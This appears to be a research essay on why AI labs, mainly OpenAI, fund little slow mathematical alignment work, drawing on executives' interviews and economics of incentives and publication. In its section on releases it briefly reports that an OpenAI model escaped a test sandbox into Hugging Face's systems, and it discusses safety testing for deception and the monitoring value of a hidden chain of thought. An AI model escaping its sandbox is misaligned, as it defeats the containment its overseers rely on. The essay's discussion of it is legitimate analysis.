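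All of this fits the workflow explanation, but Tworek and Pachocki also disagreed about the science. People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki objected to Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model architecture was more promising. Pachocki's comments in April suggest the same. When his interviewer brought up the new labs working on continual learning, and the people who had left OpenAI to pursue it, Pachocki said the movement confused him a little. He agreed that continual learning was the goal. But he thought people had been excited about GPT-3 because it could learn from material in its prompt, and that larger-scale training had so far improved that ability the most. He also expected that further ideas would be needed.

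Tworek thinks models will remain limited until they can learn directly from new data, and he is interested in replacing the transformer, the architecture that nearly all current language models use. Pachocki would presumably say that he turned down one approach to a problem that he believed OpenAI was already attacking in a better way, and never turned down long-term research itself. A research manager could similarly tell an agent foundations researcher that the company works on alignment but prefers other methods. If the manager has understood the proposal and is right about it, the quality explanation accounts for the rejection.

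Outsiders can't yet tell whether Tworek or Pachocki is right about continual learning, but the episode shows how much can depend on one person's scientific judgment. Tworek had helped create one of the company's greatest successes and had about as much standing as a researcher can have, yet he still did not prevail. The flexible pools that Chen described five months later would let a manager back an idea that the chief scientist doubts, at least on a small scale, though Chen did not connect the pools with Tworek.

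### What compute has to do with mathematics

Tworek's research needed a lot of compute, but proving theorems about agents needs almost none, so denying a theorist compute would not stop the work. The lack of mathematical alignment research at labs must therefore have another cause, even if every complaint about compute is true.

The best-known complaint about compute for safety research came from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research increasingly hard to do. He did not say how much of the 20% the team had received. The team's central plan was to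 build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run many copies of it, which takes an enormous amount of compute. Delivering the full 20% would not have helped mathematicians working on agent foundations.

Compute affects mathematics indirectly, through the value of people's time. Brockman says that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips. An idea that makes such a training run 1% more efficient saves the equivalent of 1,000 chips for the length of the run. Some of the people most likely to have that idea could also do the mathematics. Pachocki says many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or came from other theoretical fields, and Brockman says many of the people he looked up to at maths camp now work there. OpenAI has plenty of staff who can prove theorems, but as its computers get bigger, it gives up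 more when one of those people spends a year on corrigibility.

Slow mathematics takes up researchers' time, which would discourage it even at a company with very patient reviews and is a respectable reason to leave the theorems to nonprofits. But five theorists would be only 1% of a research staff of 500. A lab that thought the work had a reasonable chance of reducing a catastrophic risk could easily spare them, so the time required is not a complete explanation either.

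Leaders' attention is scarcer than money for salaries. Chen and Pachocki are better equipped than most executives to judge mathematics. Chen competed in it at school and helps coach the American team for the international programming olympiad, and Pachocki has a doctorate in a theoretical field. They could probably follow a theorist's argument if they had a free week, but they have 300 projects to rank every month or two and can't spend a week on each. An unfinished theory also takes longer to assess than a rising score.

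Compute also signals a project's priority at OpenAI, so a project that uses none lacks that sign of standing. In the Latent Space interview, Chen said a researcher's skills include convincing colleagues that an idea is promising and then fitting it into the core roadmap. A theorist who has a secure salary and doesn't have to convince anyone might still have trouble recruiting a collaborator or getting anyone to use a finished theorem. The former senior employee's remark about second-class citizens describes this problem better than it describes a shortage of chips.

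These shortages call for different remedies. A guaranteed share of compute, like the one OpenAI promised in 2023, would help a team like Leike's but not a mathematician who needs a five-year post and a colleague willing to read the proofs.

Mathematicians may soon need compute, though. Pachocki describes trying a model still in training on a set of unpublished research problems. In about an hour, it came up with ideas that he would have been proud to have in a week or two. If theorists come to rely on models like this, they will have to apply for credits, as other researchers do.

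### The reasoning programme

OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is the main counterexample to the idea that the company cannot wait for results. It released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. Chen calls reasoning "a very unpopular bet" at the time. Pre-training and post-training were both going well, so people inside the company naturally asked why anyone should work on something else. He credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to begin in earnest, and says it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind them.

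In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says that the work took years and that a lot of it didn't work. Many of OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to succeed, and they kept investing despite the early setbacks. a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interview with Chen and Pachocki, describes how software bugs could go unnoticed for months and invalidate every experiment in the meantime. The researchers also made wrong assumptions and had to rethink them from scratch.

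A defender of agent foundations could happily adopt the same interview's advice to look at well-known questions that few people consider tractable and ask exactly what makes them so hard. Researchers who believe a problem is important will find it easier to persist for years, as long as they are honest with themselves about their progress.

OpenAI's researchers had an unusually good way to keep themselves honest, which was to give a model mathematics problems and count how many it solved. Pachocki says mathematics became the "North Star" for reasoning models because it is easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem, and because problems can be made as hard as anyone likes. Chen says the company also tracked its models' results in programming contests. The models started at about the level of an average competitor and gradually improved. At one meeting Chen saw that they had passed his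 own level, and within another month or two they had passed Pachocki's.

Lightman's account shows how much these scores mattered. He had spent most of his roughly two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, partly by building specialized systems. He was less sure than Brown that the new approach would succeed. Then the team trained a model that scored higher on the mathematics tests than any earlier system. When he read its working, he saw it backtrack from a mistake and try another route, which he had not expected a language model to do. He became convinced then, and Brown says his own big moment came at around the same time.

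Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* summarizes an interview with Ashvin Nair, a former OpenAI researcher, who says progress on reasoning looked smooth from the inside even when outsiders saw sudden leaps. His account may fit the later years better than the earlier ones, since Brown says many attempts failed.

The programme had visible intermediate results, although its leaders backed it before those results were good. Even a failed attempt produced a score, so they could see how far they had to go. Altair's three years of work on agent foundations produced nothing comparable. A manager can be patient with low scores for a long time, because any improvement will be visible, but will find it much harder to be patient with a project that has no scores.

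The reasoning programme had other advantages. Its strongest supporters included people with power over OpenAI's research, and success would give the company a more capable model to sell. It also wasn't very slow. At the end of 2025, Chen dated the bet to more than two years earlier, and Lightman had worked on mathematics for about two and a half years when o1 came out. By comparison, the steps in Soares's hypothetical example of serial research take 25 years each.

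The programme is good evidence that OpenAI will continue some projects that don't succeed quickly. It doesn't show that the company could sustain work on a mathematical theory of agents, which would produce no score for years and nothing to sell at the end.

### What releases take from safety research

Release schedules put pressure on safety researchers that mathematicians elsewhere don't face. Before a company releases a new model, its safety staff test whether the model deceives users, helps with dangerous tasks or works around the limits they set for it. They look for ways to fix the problems they find, then test the fixes. They also write much of the system card, a public document that describes the model's risks and test results. If the model changes late, they may have to repeat some of this work, usually to a deadline someone else set.

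Brockman says that "so much of the compute" for Astra went into safety and alignment, and that safety, security and alignment are becoming almost the bottleneck to development. He gives no figure for that compute or for the time alignment researchers spend on a release, but he does say that OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. His interviewer pressed him on why this had not happened sooner, since an OpenAI model had already escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Production engineers are not alignment researchers, so the figure doesn't measure how much releases take away from alignment research. But it does show that a lab can move a large part of its technical staff very quickly when a safety problem becomes urgent and obvious.

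Releases may do more harm by breaking up researchers' time than by using it up. In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher who spends four weeks on each of four releases a year has 36 weeks left, in stretches of about nine. That is long enough for an experiment on a current model, but someone trying to prove a difficult theorem may need nearly all of it to get back to where they were. A lab could excuse its theorists from release work without using more compute, but their colleagues would have to do more release work and might resent them.

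A slower release schedule would not automatically help mathematical alignment ideas. Brockman recalls that OpenAI waited six months between finishing GPT-4 and launching it. A gap that long lets a safety team do its tests properly, but the tests may well take up all of the time.

Pachocki gives another reason why the next model tends to come first. He says research managers normally try to think about the longer term and not worry too much about a model's immediate quality. But models now do so much of the research that a better one speeds up everything else, including alignment work. He still wants to protect fundamental research and says OpenAI is not trying to finish every project as fast as possible. Even so, his argument makes it reasonable for a patient manager to put each new release ahead of a slow project, and gives the manager a reason to leave difficult mathematics to a later model.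 Brockman is wary of such waiting because, in his experience, AI always takes a little longer than expected to become good enough to take over a job.

Release decisions can also favour long-term safety research. When OpenAI was preparing its first reasoning model, it had to decide whether to show users the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. Pachocki felt strongly that it should be hidden, because OpenAI would eventually have to train a visible chain of thought to be polite and harmless, and researchers would lose a fairly honest view of how the model reasons. The company hid it. Pachocki admits that this also made the model harder for competitors to copy, a concern he had not thought of at first but considers valid. The decision suggests that a safety argument about future models can win at OpenAI without a benchmark result to support it, at least when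 the chief scientist makes the argument and the company also has a commercial reason to agree.

A finished mathematical theory could be very useful to the people who test models before release. For example, a release team would immediately want ARC's estimators if they could detect rare failures in a trained model. But the team wants a finished tool, and with a launch in six weeks it can do little to help researchers who may need six more years to build one.

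### How far this applies to other labs

Nearly all of this evidence is about OpenAI. Chen, Pachocki and Brockman have been unusually open about how they allocate resources, and several people who disagreed with them have spoken too. Without similar accounts from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it is unsafe to assume that they rank projects the same way or as often.

A few indirect signs suggest that the pressures are similar across the major labs. Nair says these labs have converged on similar approaches to reinforcement learning. Tworek says that they are all refining the same technology, and that anyone who wants to work outside the mainstream of machine learning will struggle to find a place. He had just left one of them after a dispute, so he had inside knowledge and a grievance. Google DeepMind might have more room for slow work, since its parent company makes its money elsewhere, and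 The Decoder guessed that Tworek would fit well there.

Tworek also praised Anthropic, which he thought had achieved a great deal with less compute and a smaller team because of its focus and strong execution. Brockman, too, cited focus when he explained why OpenAI had cancelled Sora. If focus made Anthropic successful, its competitors have good reason to copy it, and those that do will have less room for projects like Tworek's.

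## Publication cycles inside and outside the labs

Labs set their own compute rankings and release dates, but they don't set the dates of machine-learning conferences. The three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each meet once a year, with submissions due in roughly May, January and September, so researchers in the field face a major deadline about every four months. People who blame publication for the shortage of mathematical alignment research argue that this calendar rewards projects that fit between two deadlines, while a mathematical programme may need years to reach its first interesting theorem.

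One doctoral student might run experiments on current models and submit a paper at every deadline for three years, nine in all. At a typical conference acceptance rate of about one in four, about two would be published. Another student might spend those three years trying to define a corrigible agent and have nothing to submit. The first student would then have a much better CV, even though no reviewer had rejected, or even seen, the second student's work.

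The format may discourage long proofs too. The main text of a conference paper is usually limited to about ten pages, and reviewers need not read the appendix, where authors tend to put the proofs. Still, all three conferences publish theorems, and the Conference on Learning Theory publishes little else. The conference calendar makes it hard to pursue mathematics that produces nothing for years, but a theorist who can prove something modest every few months can publish regularly.

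### How long review takes

Mathematicians wait longer for referees than most scientists do. In *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, Björk and Solomon (2013) took 20 recent articles from each of 135 journals, 15 in each of nine fields, and recorded each article's submission, acceptance and publication dates.

| Field (average months) | Submission to acceptance | Acceptance to publication | Total |
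|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All nine fields | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

These averages leave out time spent at journals that rejected the paper, so many authors wait longer. Time to acceptance also varies widely. Differences between articles in the same journal account for 56% of the variation, and differences between fields for only 12%. Some mathematics journals are much slower than the average. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) found delays of one to three years at the ones it examined, and concluded that there is "no real speed pressure in mathematics", where results stay valid for a long time. The American Mathematical Society's guideline for its own journals is that an editor who has reached no decision after 12 months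 writes to the author to explain why and offers to let them withdraw the paper.

The big machine-learning conferences usually announce decisions three or four months after the submission deadline. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, is faster: *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* puts its median decision time since 2023 at about 45 or 46 days. The average mathematics paper waits more than five times as long for acceptance, although the comparison is loose because the mathematics figure includes revision time and counts only accepted papers. Much of TMLR's speed comes from machine learning's own publishing practices. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) places computer science as a whole with mathematics and economics at the slow end of journal publishing.

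Slow refereeing does little to stop people reading papers, since researchers in both fields post them online first. *Scientometric engineering* (2021) examined nearly 1.6 million papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for both fields, and found that 69% of mathematics papers and 77% of computer science papers had no DOI, the identifier that journals give published articles. The computer science figure overstates how much goes unpublished, because some leading machine-learning conferences don't issue DOIs. But both figures suggest that researchers rely heavily on preprints.

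The two fields' review times thus differ by several months. That difference could hurt a young mathematician who needs an accepted paper before applying for a job, but it is small compared with the time the mathematics can take. Faster referees would not have helped Altair, whose theory was not yet precise enough to check.

### Restrictions at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was making it harder to publish research, which one would not expect if conference deadlines governed what labs work on. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that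 "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher at the lab: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

A theorem about corrigible agents would probably not count as strategic, and a six-month embargo would matter little to a mathematician used to waiting eight months for referees. The approvals could be more of an obstacle. Two people told the Financial Times that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, which is harder when the colleagues would need a week to follow the proof. But the new rules reportedly made it especially difficult to publish work that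 could expose weaknesses in Google's products, which affects researchers who test current models for deception more than those who prove theorems about idealized agents. The restrictions may therefore have made mathematics easier to publish relative to that kind of testing.

The tighter publication rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about open research. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But current and former staff blamed rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares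 in companies about to go public. A former engineer complained that people who thought they had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which are secretive about their own models, so freedom to publish can't have been the main attraction for most of them.

### The labs' alignment blogs

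Anthropic and OpenAI both run blogs where their alignment researchers post notes and early findings. Researchers can post at any time, without waiting for a conference. A post doesn't have to fill ten pages or convince three anonymous reviewers that the idea is new. It doesn't need an experiment either. The essay on why alignment remains hard, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, was published without one.

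A theorist at either company could use such a blog to publish a definition, a failed proof or a conjecture, as Wentworth and Kosoy already do on public forums. Outsiders could then check the intermediate work of a three-year project. But the labs' blogs consist mostly of experiments on current models. Evidently the labs' staff prefer to do experiments, or their managers prefer to fund them, even when the work isn't meant for a conference.

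A defender of the workflow explanation could answer that blogs make the problem worse. A three-week experiment is too small for a conference paper but enough for a blog post, so researchers who want regular, visible results can now produce them faster. This may well happen, but then the pressure comes from whoever wants regular results, and the blog format only makes them easier to publish.

### Delayed recognition of novel papers

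A published result's value may take time to be recognized. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied how long this takes for unusual papers. According to their summary of the working paper for the economics site VoxEU, they followed citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001, across all disciplines, for 14 years.

They measured novelty by looking at each article's references. An article scored as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and it scored higher if the two journals had little in common. Only 11% of articles had any new pair. They called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

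Highly novel articles were riskier, with a spread of citations 15% wider than that of comparable articles without new pairs. Over the full 14 years, their odds of becoming a big hit, meaning one of the 1% most cited articles in their field and year, were 40% higher. But when citations were counted for less than three years, they were less likely to be big hits. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew. Moderately novel articles had a significantly better chance of being a big hit only after at least nine years. Highly novel work also appeared in journals with an impact factor 18% lower, and its success came from citations in other fields.

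So an evaluator who relies on two or three years of citations will tend to undervalue unusual work. This is good evidence that a legibility filter operates in science generally, and it supports Wentworth's suspicion that a field can overlook its best ideas for years. It is weaker evidence about slow mathematics, because the study scores papers on unusual combinations of sources, and a deep theorem that cites only familiar mathematics journals would score zero. The study also follows work only from publication, so it can't show what happens to a programme that has published nothing yet.

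Labs also don't seem to depend much on citations. Chen and Pachocki rank OpenAI's projects every month or two, before a new paper could have collected many. Their judgment may be better or worse than a citation count, but they have to make it on an even shorter horizon than the one that misled evaluators in this study.

### What racing does to quality

Short deadlines matter more when a competitor might publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In its model, a scientist decides how long to spend on a project. Taking longer improves the work but increases the risk that someone else will finish first. Important projects attract more competitors, so scientists rush them and do their poorest work on the most important questions.

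They tested this on 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each entry on objective measures of quality, such as how closely the model fits the experimental data. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting its citations from things a scientist would know in advance, including the organism it came from and how many papers others had already written about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to have teams racing to solve their structures. Scientists finished these high-potential structures about two and a half months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

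To check whether important proteins are simply harder to get right, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures have an accompanying publication, against 83% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the whole decline in quality, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen just as steeply with potential, but it fell much less. The difference suggests that competition accounts for a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a conservative estimate.

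They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some read that a rival was probably working on the same project, and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. Competition also made people hurry in versions sent to other fields, from ecology to optics, but these did not include mathematics or machine learning.

Losing a race does less harm than this behaviour might suggest. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Later researchers repaired most of the lost quality in rushed structures, usually by repeating the experiment, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

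Machine learning is crowded and fast, so rushing probably lowers the quality of some empirical alignment papers. Slow mathematical agendas have less of this pressure because few people work on them. Natural abstractions, for example, has perhaps ten researchers in the world, so none of them needs to hurry a proof for fear of a rival. Competition could still hurt these agendas if ambitious newcomers all choose popular topics instead. But Hill and Stein expect this pull to be weaker in fields where the unsolved problems aren't clearly identified, which may include alignment, since its researchers disagree about which problems are the hard ones.

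The structural-genomics groups fit the workflow explanation less well. Their position is the closest in the study to that of lab employees, because their employers don't need them to publish. Unlike their colleagues elsewhere, they spent slightly longer on the most important proteins. Their example suggests that a lab that freed its researchers from conference deadlines would get more patient work. If lab researchers still hurry, the likelier cause is the race between companies to release the best model.

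### The comparison with universities

Publication pressure might help explain why mathematical alignment is small everywhere, but it can't by itself explain a gap specific to labs, because the pressure is stronger in universities. Academics need publications to finish doctorates, win grants and get permanent jobs, while a lab can pay someone well for years without a single paper. OpenAI's researchers spent more than two years on reasoning models, aiming for a working model rather than a conference paper. Yet universities don't appear to have less slow mathematics than labs do, as they should if publication cycles were the main obstacle. Kosoy is doing doctoral research at a university, and university mathematicians in general spend years on problems that may not work out.

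The usual reply is that labs recruit from the same conference culture. They hire mainly from machine learning, where students learn that a project takes about four months and ends in a table of results, rather than from mathematics, where researchers are more patient. These hires keep their habits after the deadlines are gone, and some become managers who judge proposals much as they once reviewed papers. This could happen even at a company that had stopped submitting to conferences.

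This account is plausible, but it places the cause in the lab's recruitment rather than its routines. The remedy would then be to hire people from mathematics departments and leave them alone. But OpenAI already has plenty of mathematicians. They may have adopted their new colleagues' habits, or joined because they were tired of slow work.

Lab researchers may also have looked at the mathematical agendas and found them unpromising. Few academic mathematicians have taken up agent foundations either, even though conference deadlines did not prevent them from doing so.

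## Hiring, pay and promotion by results on current models

Researchers who expect to spend years at a lab have more reason to worry about their next performance review than about the next conference deadline. If reviews reward measured improvements in current models, a researcher working on both an experiment and a theory has a reason to neglect the theory, even if the lab values both. Economists analyzed this problem around 1990, using teachers and builders as examples.

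### When an employer can measure only one task

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) modelled an employee who divides effort between two tasks. One of its examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect creative thinking, which is much harder to measure.

Suppose the employer can measure only task 1 and pays a salary plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. As long as the employee does some of both tasks, the best rate is

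α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much more tiring one task becomes as the employee does more of the other. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

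If the tasks don't interfere with each other, C₁₂ is zero, B₂ drops out of the formula, and the employer can safely reward the measured task. If both tasks draw on the same energy, the best rate falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. With no noise, B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = ½, the best rate is 6, compared with 10 if the tasks didn't interfere. If B₂ were above 20, the best rate would be negative, and the employer would charge the employee for doing the measured task.

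In the extreme case, an hour of either task is equally tiring. Any bonus for the measured task then makes the employee stop doing the unmeasured one, because switching an hour earns money and takes no extra effort. Holmström and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a flat salary, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. They assume people like working up to a point and will do that much without a bonus.

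In an example with invented numbers, a researcher on a flat salary willingly works 40 hours a week and divides them however the lab asks. The first 20 hours of experiments are worth $100 each to the lab, and each further hour is worth only $40, because the best experiments come first. An hour of theory is worth $80, but nobody can measure that for years. Twenty hours of each produce $3,600 of value a week. The lab then introduces a bonus for measured improvements in its models, and the researcher starts working 45 hours, all on experiments, which produce $3,000. The lab gets five more hours of work and is $600 worse off even before paying the bonus, but it has measured only the increase in experimental output.

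The conclusion depends on valuing an hour of theory at $80. If it were worth less than $50, the bonus would increase the total value, so a manager who thinks agent foundations is unsound could use the same model to defend the bonus. The researcher in the example also has no preference between the tasks. Someone who loves proving theorems might ignore a small bonus, and people who choose to work on theories of agency presumably love it.

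As a remedy, Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer should divide the work even between two identical employees, giving one the most measurable tasks with strong incentives and the other everything else with weak ones. A lab following this advice would keep a few theorists on flat pay and reserve bonuses for people who run experiments. It would also need to limit the theorists' other work, since Holmström and Milgrom find that employers should restrict side activities most tightly when the main work is hard to measure. If theorists could volunteer to help with launches, where contributions are easy to see, some would gradually stop doing theory.

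### Why large firms manage innovation badly

Three years earlier, Holmström's *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1988) used a similar argument to explain why small firms seemed to produce a disproportionate share of significant innovations, a pattern he acknowledged was open to debate. He argued that large firms grow up around making and selling established products, and that the management suited to this routine work is hostile to innovation. Innovative projects are risky and hard to compare with one another, so mixing them with routine work makes it expensive to motivate people to do both.

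Bureaucracy makes this worse. Innovators need a superior who can judge them subjectively, because an honest failure and a lazy one may look the same on paper. But a middle manager who doesn't bear the financial consequences may reward flattery or personal favours. Companies therefore limit managers' discretion and ask them to document their decisions, which favours measures that are easy to verify over those that are most relevant. Companies also prefer to reward people with promotion instead of cash, because others can judge a manager's choice of whom to promote. Promotion then goes to employees who suit the next job up, and Holmström thought this might well screen out innovative personalities.

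Holmström also described how managers tend to choose projects that pay off early when investors judge their firm by its recent returns. They do this even when investors expect it, because a firm that chose slower projects would look worse than it is. This applies to Google's parent company, which is publicly traded, and would apply to any other lab that went public.

He did not think large firms could solve the problem by being more lenient. Tolerance for failure turns into slack without closer supervision, and the supervisors need a stake in the outcome. Venture capitalists have one because they own part of the companies they oversee. He recommended that established firms that need more innovation make their innovative parts more independent and financially responsible.

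A later empirical paper, *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, argues that small firms do better because they can tie engineers' pay more closely to performance, which attracts and keeps more capable people. This would not help a theorist much if nobody can measure the theorist's performance. A small AI company might just reward visible results faster than a large one.

### Paying people to explore

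A flat salary removes the financial reason to avoid theory but doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out what kind of contract would. In its model, an employee works for two periods and in each can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one. At first the new method is less likely to succeed than the familiar one. If it succeeds, the employee learns that it is probably better and keeps using it. If it fails, the employee goes back to the familiar method.

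Suppose the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time, and the new one succeeds 45% of the time until its first success and 70% after that. The table shows the average number of successes that count towards the employee's pay under three rules.

| What the employer pays for (invented numbers) | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in period 1 only | 0.50 | 0.45 |
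| Every success | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Success in period 2 only | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The new method gives the employer 1.04 successes on average instead of 1.00, but an employee who expects a decisive review after the first period is still better off avoiding it. If the employer pays for every success, the employee earns 4% more with the new method, an advantage that a little extra effort could cancel. If the employer ignores the first period, the employee earns 18% more.

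Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for early success, and someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is so risky that an early failure is good evidence that the employee tried it, the employer may even pay the employee for failing early. The employer also has to commit to these terms in advance. A series of short contracts is always worse at encouraging exploration than a long-term commitment, and sometimes can't produce any. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes people back to the familiar method, so it can help or hurt exploration.

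Manso's model fits slow mathematics only partly. Each period in the model ends in a clear success or failure, and Manso considers timely feedback essential. An employer can postpone the reward until the end of a project, but someone must then be able to tell whether the theory worked.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in laboratory experiments with 379 people. In the main experiment, participants ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, prices and recipe. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The best location was outside the school, but participants also had to change the recipe and price to do well there. The groups differed only in their pay schemes.

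| Pay | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

People paid a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. People on a fixed wage explored more, but less carefully than those whose pay depended on the last ten periods. In the fixed-wage group, 55% kept a careful record of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the other group. The threat of early termination removed nearly all the benefit of basing pay on the last ten periods, but compensation of about $2.50 restored more than half of it.

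For a lab that wants exploration, the experiment suggests that protecting people from early failure works better when there is also a later reward. But a session lasted about an hour, and participants saw their exact profits after every period. A theorist waits far longer and gets much less feedback along the way.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real scientific careers comes from medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. This American charity appoints scientists for about five years at a time, leaves them free to change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, generally gave shorter grants for defined projects and was less forgiving at renewal.

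The study compared 73 Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants and had won early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the investigators, and looked at how each person's output changed over time. They estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work. One would expect more hits and more flops from people taking larger risks.

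However, the institute looked for investigators who were about to do outstanding work, and a comparison based on their past records may miss what its selectors noticed. The appointments also brought money and prestige, so the study can't separate the effect of patience from that of a larger budget. The science blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge and perhaps too good to be true, and notes that Azoulay was unsure whether the institute's model would work beyond a narrow elite.

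A more recent survey, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), found much smaller effects. A nationally representative sample of academics considered hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made only tenured respondents more willing to take risks. The effects on research strategy were small, and most respondents were very unwilling to accept less money in exchange for more time. The paper concludes that the terms of a grant matter more for who applies than for what recipients do with it. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than real careers. Still, they suggest that a five-year theory project would change little for someone who could lose their job after one year, and that a lab wanting slow mathematics should think first about whom it hires.

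### What is known about the labs

In his interview with Latent Space, Chen said it is hard to judge researchers before they join OpenAI, but that after six months to a year it is usually clear who has the strongest trajectory and will have the most impact. He was not describing a deadline for dismissal. But a newcomer who worked at Altair's pace would need at least two more years to produce anything a colleague could check, so the early judgment would have to be based on something other than checkable work.

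Chen does describe another basis for it. Managers who have worked with many researchers notice what ideas a newcomer brings up, and whether they would have had the same ideas. A theorist could pass this intuitive test without any results, but it favours people who already think like the managers.

OpenAI doesn't require formal training in machine learning. Chen advises people who want to develop research taste to replicate papers they admire. He learned a great deal in 2018 by trying to reproduce training curves exactly. This is good preparation for work on neural networks, but people trained this way will probably learn to value problems that have training curves.

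The newsletter Engineering Leadership reports that OpenAI relies heavily on personal networks in hiring, especially for leaders. The account is about engineers, but if research hiring works similarly, mathematicians from small nonprofits may know fewer people who can recommend them. According to Anthropic's *Join the team*, the company's applicants tend to have experience in either engineering or research, and it designed its interviews around that division. The division doesn't rule out mathematicians, but someone who had spent ten years on theories of agency might not suit either interview. Anthropic's Fellows programme funds people developing as researchers, but its aim, according to the jobs site Built In, is to produce papers.

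Anthropic rates and promotes people, even though all its research and engineering hires share the title "Member of Technical Staff". One of its job advertisements seeks someone to run promotions and "biannual review cycles", and mentions ratings and promotion criteria. An earlier one sought a lead for the company's performance review programme. The shared title therefore doesn't rule out the idea that promotion discourages slow work. It probably does reduce competition for visible rank, and engineers are often first authors on the company's papers, so credit there doesn't follow the usual academic division of labour. But a company can still give its favoured researchers more money, staff or compute when everyone has the same title.

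Engineering Leadership contrasts OpenAI's approach with the formal reviews that many companies hold once or twice a year, and Built In calls OpenAI's promotion practices lightweight and ad hoc. An informal process could spare a theorist from producing evidence for a review every six months, but it could also leave them dependent on one manager's opinion, with no published criteria to appeal to.

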